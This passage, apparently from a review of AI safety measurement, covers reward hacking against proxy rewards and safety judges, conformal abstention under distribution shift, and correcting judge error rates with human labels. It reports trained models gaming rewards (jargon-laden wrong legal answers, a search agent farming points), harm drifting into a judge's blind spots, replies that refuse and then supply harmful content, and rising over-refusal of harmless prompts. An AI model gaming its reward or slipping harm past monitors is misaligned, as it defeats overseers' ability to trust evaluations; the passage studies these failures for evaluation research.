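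The fitted curves would have given a developer warning, but fitting them requires gold scores. KL divergence alone is a poor warning sign, because it rose far more under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling for a similar change in scores. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound needs gold scores only to measure their correlation, r, with proxy scores before optimization. For best-of-n sampling, the χ² divergence in the bound is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), where n is the number of replies per prompt. If proxy scores follow the same bell curve for every prompt and r is 0.8, the bound guarantees an improvement up to about 20 replies per prompt, but none beyond that. A developer who had published r and n would have known when the guarantee ran out, though not when the gold score would start to fall.

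### Later experiments with other measures of truth

Researchers have since found the same pattern with other surrogates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the rubric score and the gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the rubric score climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. The gold score came from a separate medical benchmark, so some of the initial 29 points may reflect different questions, but the additional 15 points arose during further training.

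*Better Call Reward* (2026) compared a surrogate with whether a model answered legal questions correctly. Training raised the surrogate but lowered accuracy on 320 held-out questions by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words. Accuracy fell early in training, dropping from 50% to 33% on a smaller test set between steps 15 and 45 of 476. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at that point, so a limit on it would probably not have caught the drop in time.

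*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that could earn separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. Its training reward rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to about 19.9%.

However, a flawed proxy does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy equal to the true score plus a constant. Its values are wrong, but it ranks every reply correctly, so picking the highest-scoring reply does no damage. Whether a proxy does damage depends on whether its errors favour particular kinds of reply. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of rankings but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore still lack an established formula for how far they can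 optimize against a reward model trained on a given amount of data.

Developers can detect some problems before training by doing a calculation on the old model's replies. If training includes a KL penalty of strength k, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(score/k) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained on scores from vision models, uses this formula to predict which outcomes optimization will amplify. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful but have a proxy score of 3, while all the others score 0. The ideal policy gives harmful replies 17% of the time at a penalty strength of 1, and 80% of the time at 0.5. A developer with human labels for a sample of the old model's replies could publish this forecast, but it would leave out any harmful behaviour missing from the sample.

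### Jev-as-a-Reward: training against a safety judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a safety judge as the surrogate. Jev is a commercial model that outputs a probability for a fixed question, in this case whether a reply contains harmful content. Companies can save money by accepting such a judge's confident verdicts and sending only the rest to a stronger model. Lee and colleagues set the cut-off at 93% confidence. A "confident miss" is a harmful reply that Jev rates as safe with at least that much confidence, so it never reaches the stronger model.

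In a test before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 replies that people had labelled harmful (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, had similar miss rates when they sent the same share of replies to a stronger model. Each also missed about half of the 30 harmful replies that Jev passed, but would have missed only about three if their errors were independent of Jev's. Adding a second classifier of this kind therefore catches fewer of the first one's misses than its own miss rate suggests.

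Lee and colleagues then trained two chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for 300 steps. On harmful prompts, the main version of the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. On other prompts, the reward discouraged refusals so that a chatbot couldn't score well by refusing everything. One variant added a helpfulness score on those other prompts. A second turned Jev's probability on harmful prompts into a yes-or-no verdict, and a third used GPT-4o mini's verdict instead.

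The table shows results on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that has its own classifier. Each figure is the share of requests for which the chatbot produced harmful content, and each pair of figures comes from two training runs.

| Chatbot and reward on harmful prompts | Before training | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Jev's probability | 28.7% | 16.3% / 3.3% | 3.7% / 1.3% | 4.0% / 15.3% |
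| Llama, Jev's probability, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 28.7% | 5.7% / 3.3% | 11.0% / 2.0% | 1.7% / 3.3% |
| Llama, Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 28.7% | 30.7% / 18.3% | 23.0% / 7.0% | 16.3% / 16.7% |
| Llama, GPT-4o mini's verdict | 28.7% | 4.0% / 73.0% | 27.3% / 1.7% | 6.0% / 7.7% |
| Qwen, Jev's probability | 24.0% | 8.7% / 6.3% | 7.0% / 6.0% | 5.3% / 4.7% |
| Qwen, Jev's probability, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 24.0% | 11.7% / 10.7% | 4.7% / 5.0% | 2.7% / 11.7% |

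Every run in the table ended below its starting rate, but the rate changed erratically during training. One run was at 73.0% at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200, so a published score can depend heavily on when the developer stopped training. Training also had drawbacks. Without the helpfulness score, another model preferred the trained Llama's answers to the original's only 23% and 34% of the time, compared with 59% and 53% with it. Qwen trained on Jev's probability refused 48% and 77% of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 18%.

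To test whether harm was shifting toward replies that Jev misses, Lee and colleagues had another classifier, Qwen3Guard, score every reply. Among all replies to harmful prompts, they measured the share that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe but Jev confidently passed, and compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. This share fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, for example from 1.48% to 0.54%. The harm that Jev could detect mostly fell faster, so Jev missed a growing fraction of the remaining harm.

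The yes-or-no reward had the opposite effect. Confidently passed harm rose from 2.41% to 3.93% in one run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other, even though both runs improved on HarmBench. This reward gives a reply with a 49% probability of harm the same score as one with a 1% probability. In addition, the training algorithm learns by comparing eight replies to the same prompt, and in 92% of these groups all eight received the same reward, so the algorithm could not learn from them.

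The choice of checking model also mattered. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama against WildGuard, Qwen3Guard rated less than 1% of late replies to harmful prompts as unsafe. With a second checker, gpt-oss-120b, measured rates of confidently passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of the two runs. Most of the replies behind this increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of these 310 replies unsafe.

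### People's verdicts on the confident misses

Two people then labelled 200 replies from the end of two of the Llama runs that used Jev's probability. Sixty were replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 8 of the 60. People found 2 more harmful replies among the 98 that both models had rated safe, bringing the total to 10 confident misses.

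Stronger judges did little better on these 10 cases. GPT-4o mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one, the same for both. Sending a stronger model the uncertain cases, or even every case, would therefore have helped little. With only 10 cases, though, a judge that catches one could have a true detection rate of up to about 45%.

The human labels are also unreliable. The two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. None of the 10 misses had a "harmful" label from both annotators. Of the 60 flagged replies, 0 count as harmful if both annotators must agree, 8 under the rule used, and 20 if either annotator's label is enough. The stronger judges may have missed real harm, or they may have agreed with the overruled annotator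 on borderline cases.

The audit still changes the estimate of how much harm remained. Late in these runs, about 1% of replies to harmful prompts were called unsafe by Qwen3Guard but confidently passed by Jev. People agreed with Qwen3Guard on only 2 of 18 such replies, so the confirmed rate is nearer 0.1%. The 2 harmful replies that both models had called safe also scale up to about 0.1%, because both models called so many replies safe. Harm that neither model detected could therefore be as common as the confirmed harm that only Qwen3Guard detected, but each estimate rests on two replies.

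The experiment varied measurement error under training pressure, using judgments from other models and then from people as a proxy for the truth. From a published miss rate of 11.2%, users could have learned that Jev had a blind spot, but not whether training would exploit it. The rate was the same for both rewards, yet the harm that Jev confidently passed fell under the probability reward and rose under the yes-or-no reward. Tracking that harm during training distinguished the two rewards, at least when the checker did not share Jev's blind spot. The offline test is cheap to repeat. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 test items for 14 cents and found 29 confident misses instead of 30.

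### When a risk target is out of reach

Experiments on new data mostly concern distribution shift. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, began by asking how often a guarantee is possible without shift. The study used eight datasets and six language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were finding names in text, extracting data into a fixed format, and answering factual and multiple-choice questions. The system abstains unless a confidence score reaches a threshold. Conformal risk control sets this threshold so that, with 90% confidence, the error rate among the answers given is at most a target α.

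Kotte tested 179 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score at four targets from 5% to 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. The simplest of three statistical methods certified 51 of them, and the best certified 80, or 11.2%. The best method's certificates were reliable. Over five random splits of the data, only 1 of the 409 configurations it certified exceeded its target on the test cases.

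Most configurations failed because the model made too many errors to begin with. Let μ be the error rate if the system answers everything, and let p be the share of cases it does answer. The answered cases contribute at most αp to μ. The others contribute at most 1 − p, which is their contribution if the model would have got every one of them wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives

share of abstentions ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

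For example, the largest model had an error rate of 0.24 when finding names in news articles. To reach 0.10, it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of cases. In 1,000 cases with 240 errors, withholding 156 of the wrong answers leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, or just under 10%.

This floor assumes that the confidence score picks out errors perfectly. Real scores are much worse, and if a score carries no information about errors, the model can meet the target only by answering nothing. In Kotte's comparison of model sizes, no model met the 10% target for names in news articles. The largest model met a 25% target, and at a 30% target it could answer every test case.

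The floor is easy to publish because calculating it requires only an error rate and a target. Users can check it to see whether a promised error rate is compatible with the promised share of answers, but it is not a bound on the gap. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated floor should be lowered by about 4 percentage points to allow for sampling error.

### Moving a threshold to a new dataset

Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset, with a target error rate of 10% among the answers given, and used them unchanged on another. Kotte applied thresholds for names in news articles to social media posts and Wikipedia, and thresholds for trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. With different models, this made 16 transfers. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of them and was often 30% or more. In the other two, the system answered almost nothing.

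The experiment measured errors against correct answers, so it gives a fairly clean measurement of the effect of distribution shift. The certificate from the old dataset has no term for shift and would not have revealed the problem. The abstention floor would have revealed it if someone had labelled a sample from the new dataset. Base error rates on the new dataset ranged from 40% to 84%, so any method that met the target would have had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of cases, depending on the base error rate.

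An alternative is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does this with a simple update after each case:

new level = old level + γ × (α − error),

where "error" is 1 or 0 and a lower level means a stricter threshold. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.009 and a case without an error raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one case in ten is an error. Whatever the data, the long-run error rate after T cases is within (max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(Tγ) of the target. After 10,000 cases, that is 0.9 percentage points.

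Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested several online methods on streams of prompts that change over time, including one in which a classifier scored the toxicity of a model's text. Every online method reached its long-run target, although the toxicity test treated the classifier's scores as correct even when they were wrong. The long-run bound is a mismatch term that a developer could publish, and it needs no assumption about the shift. However, it requires feedback on each case and allows long stretches with many errors as long as cautious stretches make up for them. Opoku and Banahene also derive a bound for individual prompts, but they state that it is not a computable certificate, and it contains an unknown constant.

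Kotte's adaptive version exceeded the 10% target on 14 of the 16 transfers at all seven step sizes. This is weak evidence against adaptive methods, because the update rule as printed appears to work backwards. The system answers when its confidence is at or above the threshold, but the rule lowers the threshold when errors are too frequent, so the system answers more cases. The results fit that reading, since in half of the transfers the system ended up answering at least 90% of cases, with error rates between 43% and 73%.

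But reversing the sign would not be enough to meet the target. The rule counts a withheld answer as a case without an error, so it can only control the error rate over all cases. If a system answers a quarter of its cases and its error rate over all cases is 10%, then 40% of the answers that users see are wrong.

### Monitors that hold back answers until the evidence is in

A stricter approach is to release answers only once there is enough evidence that they meet the target. Kotte's monitor keeps a running upper limit on the error rate for each candidate threshold. These limits hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check them after every case without raising the risk of a false certificate. The monitor had no violations on the 16 transfers. (Kotte's abstract says "certifies 0/16", but the main text makes clear that this figure counts violations.) On streams where the target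 was achievable, the monitor released 65–97% of answers.

The monitor needs feedback on the correct outcome for every case, including those it withholds. Kotte proves that this requirement is unavoidable if the shift can be arbitrary. A system that gets feedback only on released answers has to give users some answers under the new conditions before it can detect the change. For harms that surface months later, such a monitor would have no timely feedback.

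Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, build a similar monitor for models that keep training while in use, such as a hospital's question-answering system. Their method measures the evidence that a confidence threshold is safe as the size of a stake in a repeated bet. The stake starts at 1. For a target error rate of 10%, each correct answer above the threshold might multiply the stake by 1.05, and each wrong one by 0.55. If exactly 10% of these answers are wrong, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If the error rate is always at least 10%, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe, and 62 correct answers in a row from the start would be enough to reach it. Testing many thresholds at once requires a stake higher than 20.

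To test the method under distribution shift, Khosravi and Huo sorted medical and mathematical questions by confidence and rearranged them into adversarial orders. They ran each of the 16 resulting settings 10 times. A violation means the error rate among released answers exceeded the target.

| Method | Settings with any violation | Settings with no answers released | Runs with a violation, out of 160 |
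|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Conformal risk control, fixed threshold | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 12 | 0 | 99 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 | 135 |
| Answer everything | 16 | 0 | 160 |

Under these shifts, the new method released no answers in 9 of the 16 settings, although the abstract describes it as the only one of ten methods that both respects the target and keeps answering in every setting. The evidence that it can answer safely therefore comes from the other seven settings. It did better without adversarial ordering, releasing 29% to 72% of answers on eight benchmarks with no violations.

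These tests used an automatic checker's verdict as the ground truth, which is also the quantity the method controls, so measurement error was zero by design. In the hospital example, the checker looks for problems such as wrong doses and contraindications, and the guarantee doesn't cover harm outside those checks.

### Promising a minimum share of answers

The method in *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) certifies a system only if the data support both that at most a share α of its answers are wrong and that it answers at least a share β of new cases. The second condition rules out systems that meet their error target by abstaining on everything. The method assumes that the mix of questions changes but that the chance of an error on any given question does not.

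They tested it on 1,024 simulated settings. When the method was given the exact change in the mix of questions, it issued certificates in 583 settings. When it had to estimate the change from data, it issued them in only 8. None of these certificates was false. A simpler method that ignored the uncertainty in its estimates issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, and its failure rate was significantly above the permitted level in 662. However, in one setting the original method needed about 16,000 samples to certify reliably when it was given the change and about a million when it had to estimate it.

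The test on real data moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. The targets were to answer at least 60% of the questions and to get at most 10% of those answers wrong. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each of two language models, and the method did not report success in any of the 2,000 repetitions. With Llama 3 8B, the simpler method reported success in 99.9% of the repetitions, although 27.8% of its answers were wrong.

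Labels from the news dataset later showed that the refusals were right. At a 10% error rate, Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions, and the stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 21%. This experiment comes closest of the shift experiments to a published warning that would have worked, because the method refused before anyone had used a label from the new dataset. However, a refusal doesn't show how large the gap is. A method that refuses in 1,016 of 1,024 simulated settings will also refuse in many where the promise could be kept.

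Labelling some of the new data is often the more practical remedy. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, recalibrated a mathematics model's abstention threshold on labelled problems from a harder benchmark. Without a threshold, the model submitted wrong answers to 30.3% of the problems. The new threshold, set with a target of 6.5%, cut this to 5.8%. The model answered only about 17% of all problems correctly and left most of the rest unanswered, so roughly a quarter of the answers it submitted were still wrong.

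## Calibration studies: checking automated safety judges against human labels

People cannot read millions of chatbot replies, but they can label a few hundred. If a developer runs the automated judge on the same replies, comparing the two sets of labels shows how often the judge flags harmless replies and how often it misses harmful ones. The developer can then use those error rates to correct the judge's count of harmful replies in a much larger set.

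### Correcting a judge's count

Two numbers describe a judge that labels each reply harmful or harmless. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If R is the true rate of harmful replies, then

judge rate = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R),

and solving for R gives

true rate = (judge rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

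Suppose the judge flags 4% of replies and has an FPR of 2%. If its TPR is 80%, the true rate is 0.02/0.78 = 2.6%. If its TPR is 50%, the true rate is 0.02/0.48 = 4.2%. The FPR matters even more when harm is uncommon. With the same 4% flagged and a TPR of 80%, the true rate is 3.8% if the FPR is 1%, and 1.3% if the FPR is 3%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval combines the sampling errors in the judge's count, the TPR and the FPR, then divides the combined error by TPR − FPR, so all three errors widen the interval more when the judge is weak. Running the judge on more replies reduces only the sampling error in its count.

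### *Noisy but Valid*: testing a failure rate against a limit

Developers often have to decide whether a failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a hypothesis test for this purpose. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit and certifies the model only if the data make that implausible. The chance of certifying a model that should fail is meant to be at most 5%.

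For example, suppose the limit α is 4%, people have labelled 500 replies and found 10 harmful, and the judge has labelled another 10,000.

1. Run the judge on the human-labelled replies to estimate its TPR and FPR, say 80% and 2%.
2. Convert the limit into a judge rate, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. A model exactly at the limit would have a judge rate of 5.1%.
3. Lower this figure to allow for sampling error. With n judge labels, m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless human-labelled replies, the threshold is

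   α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ).

4. Certify the model if the judge flags a smaller share of the 10,000 replies than this threshold, which is 3.8% here.

The uncertainty in TPR and FPR makes up 93% of the variance under the square root, so more judge labels would hardly help.

Suppose the model's true failure rate is 2%, well within the limit. The judge will flag about 3.6% of its replies on average, just below the threshold, so the model passes about 60% of the time. If the developer based the test on the 500 human labels alone, the model would pass about 80% of the time. If the developer knew the judge's TPR and FPR exactly, the model would pass almost every time. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap".

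They also derive when the judge is worth using. For large samples, the judge-based test is more likely than the human sample alone to pass a safe model if and only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ].

In the example, the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 1.59. Even without false positives, a judge with a TPR of 80% would narrowly fail this condition. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5% would meet it, and the model would then pass about 95% of the time. A mediocre judge can do worse than no judge because the test uses the human labels only to measure the judge and doesn't use the finding that 10 of the 500 replies were harmful.

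Feng and colleagues first simulated the test with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They then ran it on two datasets of toxic and hateful comments, where a failure was a mistake by a small classifier, and on SafeRLHF, where people had labelled a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. False certifications stayed within the 5% target. The judge helped considerably when its TPR was high and its FPR low, but otherwise the human sample alone did better. In a simulation with a TPR of 95%, the judge's advantage disappeared once its FPR reached 50%.

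One of Feng and colleagues' worked cases shows how a small human-labelled sample can mislead. A classifier had a true error rate of 41%, above the 30% limit. In a sample of 25 tweets, the judge flagged all 8 of the classifier's mistakes but also 9 of its 17 correct answers, giving an estimated false positive rate of 53%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the larger set, and the test wrongly certified the classifier. The correction formula gives an impossible error rate of −17% for the same numbers, so a developer who also calculated that estimate would have noticed the problem. In another sample of 25, the same judge had an estimated false positive rate of zero. Feng and colleagues chose their worked cases because the two tests disagreed, so the cases are not typical.

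The 5% guarantee is also approximate, although the abstract describes it as holding for finite samples. The theorem allows 5% plus a term of unstated size, which shrinks as the numbers of judge labels, human-labelled harmful replies and human-labelled harmless replies grow. With only a few harmful replies, that term could be large. A developer who compares several judges also needs a separate human-labelled sample for choosing between them, because the best judge's score on that sample will be partly due to luck.

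### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and collaborators introduced in 2023, corrects the estimate without modelling the judge's errors. It starts from the failure rate in the human sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge rate on the large set − judge rate on the human sample).

If the judge flags a smaller share of replies in the large set than in the human sample, the human sample probably contained more harm than usual, and the formula lowers the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. If the judge is no better than chance, this λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human sample.

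This invented example compares the methods. People label 1,000 replies and find 30 harmful. The judge flags 24 of those 30 and 19 of the other 970. It flags 4.0% of a further 10,000 replies.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 4.0% | 3.6–4.4% |
| Human sample alone | 3.0% | 1.9–4.1% |
| TPR and FPR correction | 2.6% | 1.3–3.9% |
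| PPI++ | 2.8% | 2.0–3.7% |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest interval only because the calculation ignores the judge's errors. Of the other three, PPI++ is the most precise, since it uses both the human count and the judge. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, PPI methods also usually had more power than the team's own test, especially with poor judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds PPI++ more efficient than the TPR and FPR correction. Feng and colleagues accept the loss of power because explicit error rates help a developer choose a judge and see why a test failed.

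*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, still uses the judge's error rates but wastes less information. It fits the failure rate, the TPR and the FPR jointly to all the labels, and restricts the TPR and FPR to plausible ranges computed from the human sample. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all replies alike. Splitting the replies by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. However, the ranges are 75% intervals, so each will miss the true value about a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then biased.

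### Reusing a judge's error rates

The explicit correction does have one advantage over PPI. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when harmful replies are more common in the human sample than in the large set, whereas PPI can become biased. In a *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) experiment that varied the mix of labels, the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own calibration method was off by 14 points at the extremes. A developer using the correction can therefore add harmful replies to the human sample to measure the TPR more precisely.

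Correcting a judge's scores with its estimated error rates works only if those rates depend solely on whether the reply is harmful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which they also depend on which model wrote the reply. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). PPI++ with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true difference of 4.8.

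These were exam questions, but a developer who applies a judge's TPR and FPR from last year to a new chatbot runs the same risk. The risk is greater if the developer trained the chatbot against that judge, since training can leave mostly the kinds of harm that the judge misses. Fiedler recommends that reports state both error rates with confidence intervals, the size of the human-labeled sample, and whether the labeled outputs came from the model under evaluation.

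### PAC-Bayes certificates for judges

The methods above estimate a judge's error rates from labels that the judge did not train on. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses the same labels to train a judge and to bound its error rate on new replies. A PAC-Bayes bound takes the error rate on the training data and adds a penalty for complexity, which here means the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. There are at most 2⁸⁰ different 80-bit changes, so it is unlikely that any bad one fits thousands of labels by luck.

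Lamb and colleagues froze existing safety judges, trained a very small add-on for each, and then rounded and compressed the add-ons. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest add-on took about 80 bits. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models, produced add-ons of 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest dataset. The table gives the range over five judges for each benchmark. The bounds hold with 95% confidence.

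| Benchmark | Labelled training cases | Bound on the error rate, small add-on | Test error, small add-on | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

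For ordinary LoRA, the bound was 100% in every case, so it guarantees nothing. The small add-ons have informative bounds but make more mistakes. A developer with plenty of labels can do better by holding some back to test the judge. If an ordinary LoRA judge got 14.1% of 30,000 held-out BeaverTails cases wrong, a standard bound would limit its true error rate to 14.8%. Lamb and colleagues found that reserving about 10% of the labels on the two smallest benchmarks, or 1% on Aegis, gave tighter bounds than their own method. Their method is most useful when a developer cannot set aside that many labels.

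The certificate is little help in correcting a failure rate, because it bounds the judge's overall error, not its TPR. If 2.6% of replies are harmful, a judge that never flags anything has an error rate of 2.6% and a TPR of zero. A judge certified to have an error rate of at most 17% could therefore still miss every harmful reply. The certificate also holds only while the chatbot, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same, so each new version of the chatbot needs a new certificate.

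### When harm is rare

If harmful replies are rare, a random human sample contains few of them, so the estimate of the TPR is very uncertain. If people find 5 harmful replies and the judge caught 4 of them, the estimated TPR is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 28% to 99%. For the judge that flags 4% of replies with an FPR of 2%, the true rate of harmful replies could then be from 2.1% to 7.6%. The same problem affects the FPR when harmless cases are scarce. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which studies systems that recommend titles missing from a catalogue, one of the judge's error rates for a film dataset was estimated from three human labels. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

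If people label a sample of replies and find none harmful, the sample can't be used to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), but it does put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is R, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent replies is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is about 5% when R is 3/n. The 95% upper confidence limit after zero failures is therefore about 3/n, or 300 failures per 100,000 replies when n is 1,000. To rule out a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, which OpenAI estimated for extremist content in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic, people would have to label about 65,000 random replies from that traffic and find no failures.

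An automated judge can easily check many replies, but any harm it misses raises the upper limit on the harm rate. If the judge flags none of n replies, that limit is 3/(n × TPR), where TPR (true positive rate) is the share of harmful replies the judge flags. The limit is therefore twice as high for a judge that catches half of the harm as for one that catches all of it. Without a lower limit on the TPR, the absence of flags doesn't limit the harm rate.

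False positives cause a separate problem. Suppose 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful and the judge has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The judge will flag about 100 harmless replies for every harmful one. The developer could estimate the harm rate by subtracting the expected false positives from the total flagged, but getting the standard error of the false positive rate down to even half of the harm rate would take about 40 million human labels.

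Having people read only the flagged replies, about 100 in every 100,000, and count the harmful ones takes far less work. This removes the false positives, so the only remaining error is the harm the judge missed. But the 3/n rule applies to the unflagged replies too. If people read 3,000 of them and find no harm, the missed harm could still be as high as 100 per 100,000, a hundred times the true rate in this example.

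The remaining option is to measure the TPR on harmful replies from another source, such as adversarial testing. If the judge catches 160 of 200 such replies, the interval for its TPR is about 74% to 85%. This estimate applies to ordinary use only if the judge catches harmful replies equally often there, which nobody can check without finding some of those replies. *Jev-as-a-Reward* found that judges can share blind spots, so using examples flagged by another automated judge would probably make the TPR look too high.

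### When people disagree about what is harmful

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. Lamb and colleagues assume each reply has one correct label. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, let a judge abstain when it is unsure to guarantee how often its remaining choices match people's preferred reply. They assume there is exactly one such reply. Feng and colleagues name disagreement about safety as an open problem and suggest that future methods treat the true label as unobserved.

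Suppose that 200 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and that annotators recognize all 200 but also mislabel 1% of the harmless replies, or 98, as harmful. A third of their "harmful" labels are then wrong. A judge with a true TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 2%, whose mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', will agree with only 54% of the "harmful" labels. Using 54% as the TPR, the correction gives the annotators' failure rate of 3.0% instead of the true rate of 2.0%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would still converge on 3.0%.

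The correction therefore estimates how often these annotators, following these instructions, would call a reply harmful. When annotators disagree a lot, as in the human audit for *Jev-as-a-Reward*, the rule for combining their labels can affect the estimate more than sampling error does. A developer could report the corrected rate under both the strictest and the most lenient rule. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed annotators the judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls their answers toward the verdict. A judge tested this way will look more accurate than it is.

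### From a harmful label to an injury

The calibration studies above estimate how well a judge reproduces human labels. Even a unanimous label describes a piece of text, not its effect on the reader, and none of these studies follows users to find out whether a reply hurt anyone. They therefore don't measure how much error comes from using human labels as a proxy for harm.

The same two rates could describe how well human labels match actual injury. The TPR would be the share of replies leading to injury that annotators call harmful, and the FPR would be the share of replies injuring nobody that they call harmful. Estimating these rates would require a sample of conversations with known outcomes, and rare events would be a bigger problem than before, because most harmful replies presumably injure nobody.

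Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators would label 100 of a million replies harmful, and that one of those 100 leads to an injury. Suppose also that 1 in 100,000 of the remaining replies leads to an injury, for example because a user follows generally sound advice that is wrong for them. That adds 10 more injuries. A developer who eliminated every reply labelled harmful would report a failure rate of zero but would have prevented only 1 of the 11 injuries.

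## Document reviews: what developers report and what the rules require

A reader can correct a published failure rate for a judge's mistakes only if the developer also publishes the judge's error rates. Correcting for sampling error and distribution shift also requires figures from the developer. Few safety tests come with all of these numbers, and the main rules in the EU and the United States let developers omit them.

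### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They classified each one by which risks it can detect, how it quantifies them, and how its scores relate to the real world.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks their designers defined in advance, such as replies to a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk, for example by having a program rewrite prompts until one succeeds. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented well but that safety tests usually omit, such as distribution shift. Only two look for behaviour nobody had anticipated.

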